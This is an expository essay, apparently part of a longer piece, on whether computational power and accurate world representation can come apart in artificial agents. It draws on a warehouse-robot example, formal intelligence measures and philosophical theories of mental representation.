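# Computational ability and accurate representation of the world in artificial agents

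## What is computational ability, and what is an accurate representation of the world?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its computational ability is how well it can search through options, carry out long calculations and solve problems. It represents the world accurately to the extent that something inside it, such as a map or a pattern of activity in a neural network, matches the way things are. Perception researchers call an accurate representation veridical.

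Computational ability and an accurate representation of the world do not obviously have to go together, though people tend to imagine a clever machine as having both. An agent might be a powerful computer and yet be wrong or out of date about the place it acts in, or it might have a sound and current picture of its surroundings with very little computing behind it. Whether either case is possible depends heavily on how the two terms are defined. Each has several senses in the literature, and on some of them the answer follows from the definition alone.

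### A robot in a warehouse

A robot that fetches goods in a warehouse is an example of an agent. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions can affect or its observations can depend on, including the racks, pallets, floor and people. The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including the position of every box. The robot receives only observations, never the full state, and each observation, such as a laser scan of the next few metres, leaves out most of the warehouse. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to turn its observations and goal into actions.

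Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the usual notation for this arrangement, which goes by the name of a partially observable Markov decision process. At time $t$ the state is $s_t$, the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$. Two probability distributions describe an environment $e$:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, e)$$

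The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". The next state depends on the present state and the robot's action, and the sensor readings depend on the state. The policy is also a distribution, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$, where $g$ is the task and $h_t$ is the history of all observations and actions so far. None of these expressions includes a map. Any rule for choosing actions based on histories counts as a policy, and a robot could in principle follow one without storing anything that resembles a floor plan.

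This robot stores a map of all the rack positions, which engineers loaded on the day of installation, and uses it to plan routes. The map is a representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something in the environment and can be accurate or inaccurate. Whether it is accurate depends on the building as well as the map, so nobody could find out by reading the robot's software alone.

### Three senses of computational ability

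The most abstract sense of computational ability is universality, the capacity, given enough time and memory, to carry out any computation that a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised model of a computer) can. Memory limits aside, the robot's onboard computer has this capacity, and so does a cheap phone. A machine is either universal or not, and all universal machines can simulate one another. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) relies on this fact. A universal machine can run any program written for a different universal machine once it has read an extra program for simulating that machine, and the length of the extra program doesn't depend on the task. Universality concerns which programs a machine could run, not which program it does run or with what data, so a universal computer can plan routes on a false map as readily as on a true one.

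Processing capacity is how much computation a system can do in practice: its speed, its memory and the depth of its search. For the robot, it might be the number of routes it can compare before it has to move. Li's speculative preprint *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) lists finite memory, computation rate and bandwidth between agent and environment as limits on any physical agent. Bandwidth differs from the other two because it limits how much the robot can find out, and a faster processor does not increase it.

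General problem-solving ability is how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

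Here $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter identify with its policy, and $\mu$ is an environment. The environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, with each observation, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In the warehouse example, the agent might receive a small reward for each parcel that arrives. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward that $\pi$ collects in $\mu$. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, so $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ always lies between 0 and 1.

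$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal machine (the "reference machine"). The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every additional bit, so simple environments count for most of the score. Legg and Hutter use this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The weighted sum over all environments, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

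In their examples, an agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that keeps a table of which action brought which reward after which observation scores higher, since most environments have some regularity that such a table can exploit. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores lower than the table-keeping agent, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the others. Deep Blue had plenty of processing capacity but hardly any general problem-solving ability, so at least two of the three senses are distinct.

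No program can compute $K$, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is also incomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. Changing the reference machine can also change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents but concede that they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights.

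Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) raise a different objection in *Open Ended Intelligence*. They argue that the definition takes too much as given: the agent's goals, its computing capacity, and the boundary between the agent and its environment. That boundary matters for the warehouse robot if its map sits on a central server. An outdated map is a false representation if the server counts as part of the agent. If the server counts as part of the environment, the map is a misleading observation, and the robot's internal state may contain no error until the map arrives.

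### Three grades of accuracy

In the most obvious sense, the robot is accurate when it is right about the present state, such as when rack 14 stands where the map shows it. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) divides this accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average estimate is to the real value, and precision is how close repeated estimates are to one another. If the rack stands 12.5 metres from the door and the robot's estimates cluster within two centimetres of 12.0, they are precise but not true. Computation can improve precision without improving trueness. Averaging a hundred independent laser readings cuts the scatter to a tenth, but if the laser is off by half a metre, the average is too.

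An agent may also have a world model, which is an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the agent's actions. The robot needs one to predict how far it will roll after braking with a full load, or whether a stack will topple when it pulls out a lower box. In the notation above, a world model approximates $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$. A robot can have a perfect floor plan and still make these predictions badly, or make them well while relying on an outdated floor plan.

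Zhu warns that the term "world model" is still ambiguous. Researchers use it for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model of the world. We therefore learn little from hearing that a system "has a world model" unless we also know what the model predicts and from what.

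Both of these standards require a match with the environment itself. Task-relative accuracy is a weaker standard, which a representation meets if it keeps every distinction between states that the agent's tasks require, even if it keeps no others. A robot that moves sealed pallets has to represent their positions and weights, but not their colours. Legg and Hutter similarly note that a hypothesis that fails to model much of the environment may still be optimal, provided that the missing parts don't affect reward. In their limiting case, the environment is immensely complicated but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that represents nothing performs as well as any other.

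Li argues that a bounded agent must discard distinctions. To learn what usually follows a situation, the robot has to encounter that situation more than once, and raw laser scans almost never repeat exactly. If there are $N$ equally likely scans, the chance of any exact repeat among $T$ of them is roughly $1 - \exp(-T^2/2N)$. For a million scans drawn from $10^{30}$ possibilities, that is about $5 \times 10^{-19}$. Real scans are far from equally likely, so repeats are more likely than the formula predicts. The robot still has to group scans together, and Li proposes grouping those whose differences are irrelevant to its goal. The preprint's larger claim, that thermodynamics forces intelligent systems to develop language and logic, is much more doubtful, but the case for grouping doesn't depend on it.

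Poth and colleagues take the example of the tick from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll to show how little an animal may need to represent. The tick waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off, then lets go, and often enough it lands on an animal. Its internal states need to distinguish little beyond whether the chemical is present.

The weakness of task-relative accuracy is that a representation can lose it when the tasks change. If the manager reassigns the robot to sorting parcels by colour, its representation becomes inadequate, even though the warehouse hasn't changed and every entry in the map is still true.

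### How a map goes stale, and how a robot corrects one

A representation can also become inaccurate when the world changes, even if the agent's computational ability stays the same. If the night shift pushes a rack across aisle 7 on Monday, the robot has the same memory, processor and software on Tuesday, but its map is wrong. Other changes make the world model inaccurate without affecting the map. If a contractor puts a slippery coating on the floor, every rack is still in its place, but the robot's predictions about braking are wrong.

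The robot now needs to adapt, that is, to change its model or behaviour to fit an environment that is new or has changed. Adapting the model can take very little computation. Suppose the robot starts with a prior (the probability it assigns to a hypothesis before it has any evidence) of 1% that something blocks aisle 7, and its scanner reports an obstruction 95% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there is none. By Bayes' rule, each report of an obstruction multiplies the odds of a blockage by 95/5, or 19. The first report raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16%. If the scanner's errors are independent, a second report raises the probability to 78% and a third to nearly 99%, so three multiplications are enough to correct the map.

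Suppose the robot had a processor ten thousand times as fast, but a prior of exactly zero for a blockage. It could compare an enormous number of routes through aisle 7, but no number of scans would change its map, because nineteen times zero is zero.

An agent can adapt its behaviour while its model of the world stays wrong. A robot that backs out and tries the next aisle whenever it bumps into something will still deliver its parcels, a little late, without correcting its false map. An engineer could also make the map accurate again by uploading a new one, without the robot adapting at all. Legg and Hutter similarly contrast Kasparov, who would still be a formidable chess player after a change in the rules, with Deep Blue, which would be useless until people had reworked it.

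### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Some accounts of intelligence include accuracy in the definition. Poth and colleagues propose that biological intelligence is accurate prediction, and that intelligent behaviour is adaptive control that reduces uncertainty in a changing environment with limited information. They consider it misleading to equate biological intelligence with the complexity of an organism's internal computations, because an organism must also carry accurate predictions from one context to another, as a New Caledonian crow does when it bends a wire into a hook to reach food. On this account, nothing could be highly intelligent and badly wrong about its surroundings. This may be a good theory of biological intelligence, but it settles the question about machines by definition, because the robot with the fast processor and the zero prior would not count as intelligent.

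Chollet's well-known definition does the same for adaptation. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. With some subscripts left out, the formula is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

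The average covers the tasks $T$ in the chosen scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value one places on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that curriculum. $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that the system cannot get from its starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. In the denominator, $E$ is the relevant new information the system takes in during training, and $P$ is its priors, Chollet's term for all the relevant information the system starts with, not just probabilities.

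If two robots reach the same skill in an unfamiliar warehouse, but engineers gave one a detailed plan of the building and the other worked out the layout in an hour, the second is more intelligent by this measure. A robot that could already do the job on arrival scores close to zero because its $GD$ is close to zero. Chollet's reason is that developers can produce skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. With a large enough table of situations and responses, a program will master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited training data, but it will be brittle in situations the table does not cover. The formula does not include speed of computation, which Chollet treats as a separate kind of efficiency that one could add.

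By Chollet's definition, a system that cannot adapt is not intelligent. An intelligent system can still represent the world inaccurately, at least for a while, because a fast learner may know nothing yet about a new environment.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, observes that Chollet's approach rejects the assumption, shared by the others, that intelligence is a quantity of performance. It also sees a risk in tying the definition to one class of abstract puzzles. (Chollet built a puzzle benchmark, ARC, to go with the definition, and its latest successor is ARC-AGI-3.) *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*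 classes a trained system whose learning has been switched off as a product of intelligence, like a written proof. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats the efficiency of learning and the structure already learned as separate quantities, so such a system has zero efficiency of acquisition but not zero intelligence. Chollet does not insist on the word "intelligence" and allows that many definitions may be valid in different contexts.

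If computational ability means universality, it doesn't guarantee an accurate map. This again follows from the definition alone, because a universal computer can hold any map, including a false one. An agent with great processing capacity can also have a false map, like the robot with the zero prior. But whether more capacity tends to bring accuracy in practice is still a factual question. It might, for instance, because a system that can examine more hypotheses is more likely to find the right one.

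General problem-solving ability leaves the most questions open. A high $\Upsilon$ requires adaptive behaviour, because the same policy has to earn reward in a vast number of environments and the agent can tell which one it is in only from its history. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings and do not require them to look intelligent. A high score also does not guarantee success in any particular building. Total failure in a warehouse whose shortest description is 1,000 bits long lowers $\Upsilon$ by at most $2^{-1000}$, although an agent that failed there would presumably also fail in many simpler environments, which would lower its score more. Neither the formula nor the informal definition behind it settles whether an agent could succeed in so many environments with a false model of its surroundings, or with no model.

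## What would each ability look like in a machine without the other?

The warehouse robot's map was easy to assess because engineers made it as a map of that building, and anyone could compare the two. A thermostat or a chess engine contains nothing so easily recognised as a representation. Before we can ask whether such a machine is accurate about its surroundings, we need to know whether any of its internal states are about its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that the truth of a belief that today is sunny depends partly on the weather and partly on the belief being about sunshine rather than heat. If none of a machine's states are about the world, the machine is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

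Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent something. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, thinks researchers have done well at explaining how machines process symbols but are "still a bit iffy" about how the symbols get their meaning. Four accounts dominate the discussion, and they differ most in how they explain error.

### What makes a state about something outside?

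The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever reliably causes it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed this idea around 1980 using communication theory. A signal $r$ carries the information that $F$ is the case if $P(F \mid r) = 1$ and $F$ would be less than certain without the signal. If a doorbell rings only when someone presses the button, its ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button.

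This makes error hard to explain. Suppose damp wiring sometimes sets the bell off. The probability of a visitor given a ring is now below 1, so the ring no longer carries the information that someone is at the door. It carries only the information that either someone is pressing the button or the wiring is damp, which is true every time it rings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses this "disjunction problem" for a mental state that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. The problem is to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". Jerry Fodor replied that the mistaken causes depend on the correct one. If dogs didn't cause the state, blows to the head wouldn't either, but dogs would still cause it if blows to the head didn't. The doorbell doesn't fit this pattern, since damp would ring it even if the button had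 never been connected.

Dretske's solution was to add a function. Feser (2010) explains this step with a malfunctioning doorbell. We still take its ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. People gave the bell its function, but Dretske wanted cases where nature provides one, and he chose marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets called magnetosomes. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria down along the earth's magnetic field, away from surface water with more oxygen than they can survive. A bar magnet can send them up into that water, where they die, and Dretske could then say that the magnetosome had misrepresented something. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that this combination of correlation and function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory.

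In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a signal means depends mainly on function, and in particular on the part of the system that uses the signal. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates her approach with vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear the leopard alarm and look up when they hear the eagle alarm. A call is true in the circumstances where the hearers' response helps them survive. A leopard call is therefore false when there is no leopard nearby, and it would still mean "leopard" even if most such calls were false alarms. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to explain error and unreliable signals as an advantage of such theories.

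The main objection, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are indeterminate. The bacterium's magnets might be for finding north or for avoiding oxygen. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, by DeLancey, explains that Millikan chooses oxygen because a signal about north would be of no use to the bacterium. The choice determines whether there is an error at all, since a magnetosome beside a bar magnet still accurately indicates the direction of the local field. Godfrey-Smith also notes the controversial consequence that an organism's history affects what its present thoughts mean. On this view, a robot that came together by accident would at first represent nothing, even if it were identical in every part to one from the factory.

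Causal and functional accounts of representation also have difficulty allowing for systematic error. Under both, a state tends to qualify as a representation of a condition if it regularly accompanies that condition and is useful for that reason. This leaves little room for a state that is wrong in the same way every time, as our experience of colour would be if objects had no colours. Defining representation this way partly settles in advance whether perception could be useful but systematically false.

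Shea's book adds a third kind of link, structural correspondence, which is what a paper map has. Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be items inside the system and let $f$ assign each of them to something in the world. A relation $V$ among the inner items corresponds to a relation $H$ in the world if

$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H\big(f(v_i), f(v_j)\big) \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

On a map, $V$ might be "within 5 centimetres of" and $H$ "within 5 kilometres of". This condition is far too easy to meet, because for any assignment $f$ one can define some $V$ that satisfies the condition. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded to the settlements and rivers of India before the colonial survey mapped them. He therefore requires that the system's processing be sensitive to $V$, that $H$ matter for the system's tasks, and that the correspondence help explain how the system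 performs those tasks.

Rats meet these requirements. A place cell is a neuron that fires when the rat is in one particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. Before a run, the cells fire in the order of the route the rat is about to take. Shea supposes, simplifying a little, that the rat compares several such sequences and follows the shortest. If so, when one cell activates another, the activation represents that their two places are close together. The vervets' calls have no such structure. We could rank the calls by how high off the ground eagles, leopards and snakes usually are, but the monkeys don't compare one call with another, so the ranking represents nothing.

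The rat's map is wrong if someone has walled off the passage between two places but the cells for those places still activate each other. The correspondence then fails for that pair, so the account has to allow correspondences that are approximate or that held only when the rat learned the layout. The worry about history also applies to this account, because Shea derives a system's tasks largely from what evolution or learning has stabilised.

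Daniel Dennett treats representation as a matter of interpretation. He imagines an American vending machine that accepts quarters being shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coins minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and metal. For Dennett, whether the machine mistakes its first quarter-balboa for a quarter or correctly detects a quarter-balboa depends on whether the new owners chose it to detect those coins, and nothing inside the machine could settle the question. Millikan would agree up to this point. But Dennett says the same of human thoughts, whereas his opponents believe that there is a deeper fact about what a person means.

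Frances Egan separates the mathematical function that a mechanism computes from the gloss that a theorist puts on it. A filter in the visual system that responds to edges would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, but a theorist would have no reason to call its outputs edges. A state can be wrong only relative to the gloss, so an unfamiliar environment can make a system less accurate without changing what it computes. *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, a forum post, makes a similar point about phones. The same string of bits might be an integer, a word or a date, and the phone's internal physical state does not determine which.

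The usual objection to explaining meaning by interpretation is that it leads to a regress. Words plausibly get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them, but, as Shea points out, thoughts can't get their meaning in the same way. Dennett holds that all meaning is at least partly derived, but many philosophers find this harder to accept than the regress it solves.

### Powerful computers that are blind to their surroundings

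Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together. A cell at 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. A cell at 1 becomes 0 if both neighbours are 1, and otherwise stays at 1. Starting from a single 1 on a row of zeros, the first four patterns are 1, 11, 111 and 1101. In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule is universal, provided that the starting row has a suitable repeating background that extends endlessly in both directions.

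The automaton has no sensors, and nothing outside the row affects it after the start. If somebody sets the starting row at random, none of the automaton's states track the room it runs in, nobody has given them a function, and any correspondence with the room is of the pebble kind. A programmer could encode today's air pressures in the starting row and use the automaton to forecast the weather. Its states would then be about the weather, at least for the programmer, but only because of how the programmer set them up and reads them. Rule 110 is therefore a clear case of universality without accuracy of any grade. The example shows little about processing capacity, since a universal system can be too slow to be useful.

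An automatic theorem prover has more practical power. It searches for a series of steps from premises to a conclusion, often by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looking for a contradiction. If its premises are that every rack in the warehouse is bolted down and that unit 14 is one of those racks, it will derive that unit 14 is bolted down, even if somebody removed the bolts last week. Its rules guarantee that true premises lead to true conclusions, but the premises have to come from somewhere else. Theorems of pure mathematics hold in every building, so they can't go out of date, but they also give the prover no information about the building it is in.

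A chess engine represents something outside itself on all four accounts. Engines commonly store a position as twelve 64-bit words, one for each type of piece in each colour, with a bit for every square. The bits change with the players' moves, and programmers chose them to record the board. The search uses relations among the bits, for instance when it shifts a whole word to find every square that the white pawns attack. Users read the bits as positions. The engine also has an exact world model of the game, because the rules determine which position follows from each move.

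It represents nothing beyond the board, however. Deep Blue could examine around 200 million positions a second, but a member of the IBM team had to move its pieces and type in Kasparov's replies. If he had typed the wrong square, the machine would have calculated just as deeply about a position that was not on the table. If the hall had caught fire, it would have gone on looking for the best move. So whether a chess engine has power without accuracy depends on whether its environment is the game or the room. (Networks that learn chess from game records, with no board built in, are a different matter.)

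A commenter under *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* recalls that people once expected good chess to require general strategic thinking, and notes that programs achieved it with methods that did not carry over to other domains. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe a long period in which machines could outdo people wherever the rules were fixed but could not manage a trip to the grocery or an open conversation. They think language models have ended that division. Because a chess engine has so little general problem-solving ability, it can't show that a machine with a great deal of it could represent just as little of the world.

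A computer that runs a detailed simulation of a city, with weather and traffic but no sensors, can have enormous processing capacity and predict its own simulated events perfectly, yet it may represent nothing outside the simulation. Suppose its river floods on the same day as a river in a real city. If nobody built the simulation from that city or uses it to learn about the city, the match is a coincidence, and the simulation represents the real flood only to an observer who chooses to interpret it that way. If engineers built the simulation from survey data, its streets represent real streets, and it becomes inaccurate when the council closes one of them.

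Sleeping rats resemble the simulation that engineers built from a survey. Their place cells replay earlier routes without current input driving them, and in Shea's view the cells still represent places because of how they respond and what they do when the rat is awake. A system that loses contact with the world can therefore keep its old representations, though they may become outdated. A system that never had contact has no representations of the world, except on the interpretation account.

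### Simple devices that keep track of something

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the temperature changes and opens or closes the heating circuit. The bend varies with the temperature, and the designers chose it for that reason, so it can count as a representation under both the causal and functional accounts. It is accurate only in the task-relative sense, because the circuit distinguishes only between temperatures above and below the setting.

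If someone puts a candle under the thermostat, it turns the heating off in a cold room. We could say that it misrepresents the temperature of the room or that it correctly represents the temperature of the air next to the strip. The bacterium raised the same problem, but here we can ask the manufacturer which temperature the device was meant to track. Shea's structural correspondence doesn't help, because the switch responds only to whether the strip has passed one point, never to a relation between two of the strip's states. But Shea treats plain correlation as a separate source of content, and the thermostat might qualify that way.

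Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* are a more convincing case. An ant wanders over the sand in search of food and then runs almost straight back to a nest hole that it can't see. It keeps track of its position by path integration, which means adding up the length and direction of every stretch of the journey. If stretch $i$ has length $d_i$ and compass direction $\phi_i$, the ant's position relative to the nest is

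$$x = \sum_i d_i \cos\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i d_i \sin\phi_i$$

and the way home is the vector $(-x, -y)$. An ant that has gone four metres east and three metres north is five metres from the nest, whatever loops it made on the way. Two running totals are enough, though the ant's brain need not store them in this form.

Experimenters can make these totals wrong. If they move an ant away from a feeding site, it runs in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken it home from the feeding site, then starts to search. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf found in 2006 that ants measure distance by something like counting steps. They glued stilts to the legs of ants that had just reached the food, and these ants ran about 50% too far on the way home. Ants with shortened legs stopped well short. Both groups got the distance about right when they had also walked out to the food on their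 altered legs.

These results are hard to describe without saying that the ant represents where the nest is and that the representation is now false. The ant's internal total normally varies with its distance from home, and presumably evolved to bring it back. A larger total also produces a longer run, so the ant uses the correspondence between the total and the distance. In normal conditions, the ant therefore has an accurate and current representation with very little processing capacity. The representation is narrow, since the ant keeps track of the nest's direction but not of whether somebody has moved the ant.

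### Do governors and reactive robots represent, or only respond?

James Watt's governor, from the 1780s, keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used it in 1995 to argue that a system can control something well without computing or representing anything. A programmer might solve Watt's problem by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve. The governor has no such steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

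The angle $\theta$ between the arms and the spindle obeys the equation

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \Omega^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where $\Omega$ is the spindle's rate of rotation, $l$ the length of the arms, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $r$ a measure of friction. At a steady speed the arms settle where $\cos\theta = g/(l\,\Omega^2)$. With arms half a metre long, that is about 38 degrees at 5 radians per second and 57 degrees at 6, so anyone could read the speed from the angle. While the speed is changing they could not, because the arms take time to swing, and this is when the governor has most to do. Van Gelder's view was that angle and speed continuously influence each other, and that the equation describes this better than any talk of one standing for the other.

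William Bechtel replied that the angle does stand in for the speed, because the speed affects the valve only through the angle, and the linkage uses the angle to correct the speed. The time lag doesn't seem decisive to me, since a thermometer also lags behind the air temperature but still represents it.

If a stiff hinge keeps the arms too low, it is natural to say that the governor registers too low a speed and the engine runs fast as a result. On the causal and functional accounts, then, the governor is much like the thermostat. Van Gelder's stronger point is that the equation already predicts everything the governor does, so calling the angle a representation explains nothing further. This is more plausible for the governor than for the ant, because the spindle is always connected to the engine, while the ant has to find a nest it can't see.

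Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a related argument using working robots. "Intelligence without representation" (1991) criticized the standard design of the time, in which a robot built a central model of its surroundings, used it to plan, and then acted. Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which ran from sensing to action. In one robot, the lowest layer used sonar to avoid obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but no layer kept a map for the others to use. Another robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from the laboratory's offices. Brooks concluded that explicit models get in the way of simple intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. A robot that senses its surroundings at every step has no map that could become outdated when objects are moved.

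Such a robot can't take account of anything it isn't currently sensing. David Kirsh raised this objection the same year, arguing that much of what people do depends on things that are absent or merely possible. Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's laboratory, soon built a layered robot called Toto that recorded landmarks and could find its way back to them.

It is also doubtful that Brooks's robots had no representations. A sonar reading that stops a robot varies with the distance to obstacles, is used because it does, and can be wrong, as when a soft curtain returns no echo. Brooks conceded that an extremist might call the numbers passing between his processes implicit representations, but he thought they differed too much from ordinary representations to be called that. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have used his robots as evidence that simple minds have no content. In the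 discussion under *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a blog post on their work, one participant asks why the robots should be credited with cognitive capacities at all. Another grants the example for the sake of argument but denies that much of interest follows about the central cases of cognition.

There may be no single right answer. Lockery and Stich (1989), in a critique of Dretske, argue that significantly different notions of representation may each help to explain intelligent and adaptive behaviour. On an undemanding notion, thermostats, governors and Brooks's robots all have accurate representations with hardly any computation. If a representation must also guide behaviour towards something out of reach of the senses, only the ant qualifies, and the others are cases of successful behaviour without representation. (Theorems that link good control to internal models bear on this too, but they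 use notions of "model" of their own.)

### Meaning that does not depend on the world

Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, defines meaning without reference to the environment. It identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a system, that is, with the ways the system's parts constrain one another's past and future states. According to the theory, what an experience means to the subject is the same as how it feels. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), Mayner, Juel and Tononi conclude that a dream and a perception with the same internal structure have the same meaning.

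Mayner and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated network of 13 on-off units. Eight units copy a row of eight sensors, four detectors each take input from five of those units, and a single unit at the top responds when any detector does. The detectors respond to "segments" of two or three neighbouring active units. The network is placed in three environments. In the first, a process generates segments of three. The second has only segments of two, which sometimes overlap and look like a segment of three. The third is pure noise, in which the pattern appears by chance. When the sensors show the same pattern and the network responds with the same state, its internal structure is identical in all three environments, but only the first has a process generating segments of three for the percept to refer to.

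The same activity can also have different meanings. Mayner and colleagues built a second network whose detectors respond to one or three active units. A segment of three puts both networks into the same state, so recording only their activity would not reveal any difference. But their structures differ because the detectors would have responded differently to other patterns.

How well a system fits its environment is a further question, for which Mayner and colleagues propose a measure called matching. They add up the amount of internal structure that a sequence of stimuli triggers, counting each component only once, so that the total is high when the responses are both rich and varied. Call this total $D_p$. Leaving out a step that selects the best stretch of the sequence, matching is

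$$\mathcal{M} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_p(\text{stimuli from the environment}) - D_p(\text{random stimuli})\big]$$

In 32 trials of four stimuli each, both networks scored higher in the environment their designers had wired them for. According to this theory, a dreaming brain can have a rich structure even when current stimuli trigger almost none of it.

The matching formula has no term for accuracy. It gives higher scores to responses that are richer and more varied than the responses to noise, so a system that met every real scene with a different elaborate fantasy could presumably score well. Mayner and colleagues acknowledge that matching need not capture the causes at work in an environment, though they expect evolution and learning to align the two. A dreaming system could also have a great deal of integrated structure without being a powerful computer, because the amount of such structure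 isn't computational ability in any of its three senses. The full calculation was infeasible even for 13 units, so Mayner and colleagues computed a representative part of the structure. They also assumed without checking that each network formed a single irreducible whole.

### Treating a signal as real

Many researchers reject integrated information theory outright. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 letter that called it pseudoscience, and Hakwan Lau co-wrote both. The paper starts from what perception does for an agent. An animal or machine that can imagine, or whose circuits are noisy, needs a way to tell which of its internal signals currently reflect the world. Psychologists call this perceptual reality monitoring.

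Demin and colleagues define "functional sentience" as the processing of sensory signals that are both assertoric and qualitative. A signal is assertoric if the system treats it as showing how things are and cannot easily ignore it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines whose arrowheads point in different directions still look unequal to someone who has measured them. A signal is qualitative if the system automatically registers how similar it is to its other sensations, as when red looks closer to pink than to blue. A language model may have learned from text that people see red as closer to pink, but this is information about how others perceive colours.

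Demin and colleagues describe an agent that has, besides its sensations, a Reality Model, which is its best estimate of the present state of the environment. They suggest that insects behave as though their senses could not be wrong. An ant that runs towards a nest that isn't there fits this description. When an optical illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, an agent with a Reality Model can still know that they are equal.

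Such an agent would have one neural network that produces percepts and a second that estimates the probability that each percept is accurate. The second network could learn by comparing different senses, such as checking a sound against what the cameras show. Where no such check exists, it could predict the next percept from earlier ones and give a lower probability to percepts that differ greatly from the prediction. The idea is that hallucinations from random noise are often less predictable than real signals.

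A monitor of this kind would help a machine that runs rich simulations avoid acting on them as if they were perceptions. But a signal that the monitor classifies as real can still be inaccurate. A monitor that relies on predictability would accept a smooth, consistent hallucination. It would also flag as suspect a true report that a rack now stands across aisle 7, because the rack was not predictable from the robot's past experience.

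One objection to the proposal as an account of sentience is that it may be too easy to satisfy. Demin and colleagues admit that functionally sentient machines seem relatively easy to build. They claim only that a machine with assertoric and qualitative pain signals would meet a useful and meaningful notion of sentience, not that it would be fully conscious as people are. They also assume that the right computations are enough for sentience, and a philosopher who doubts this will not accept that such a machine feels anything.

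## Would unlimited computing power guarantee an accurate model of the world?

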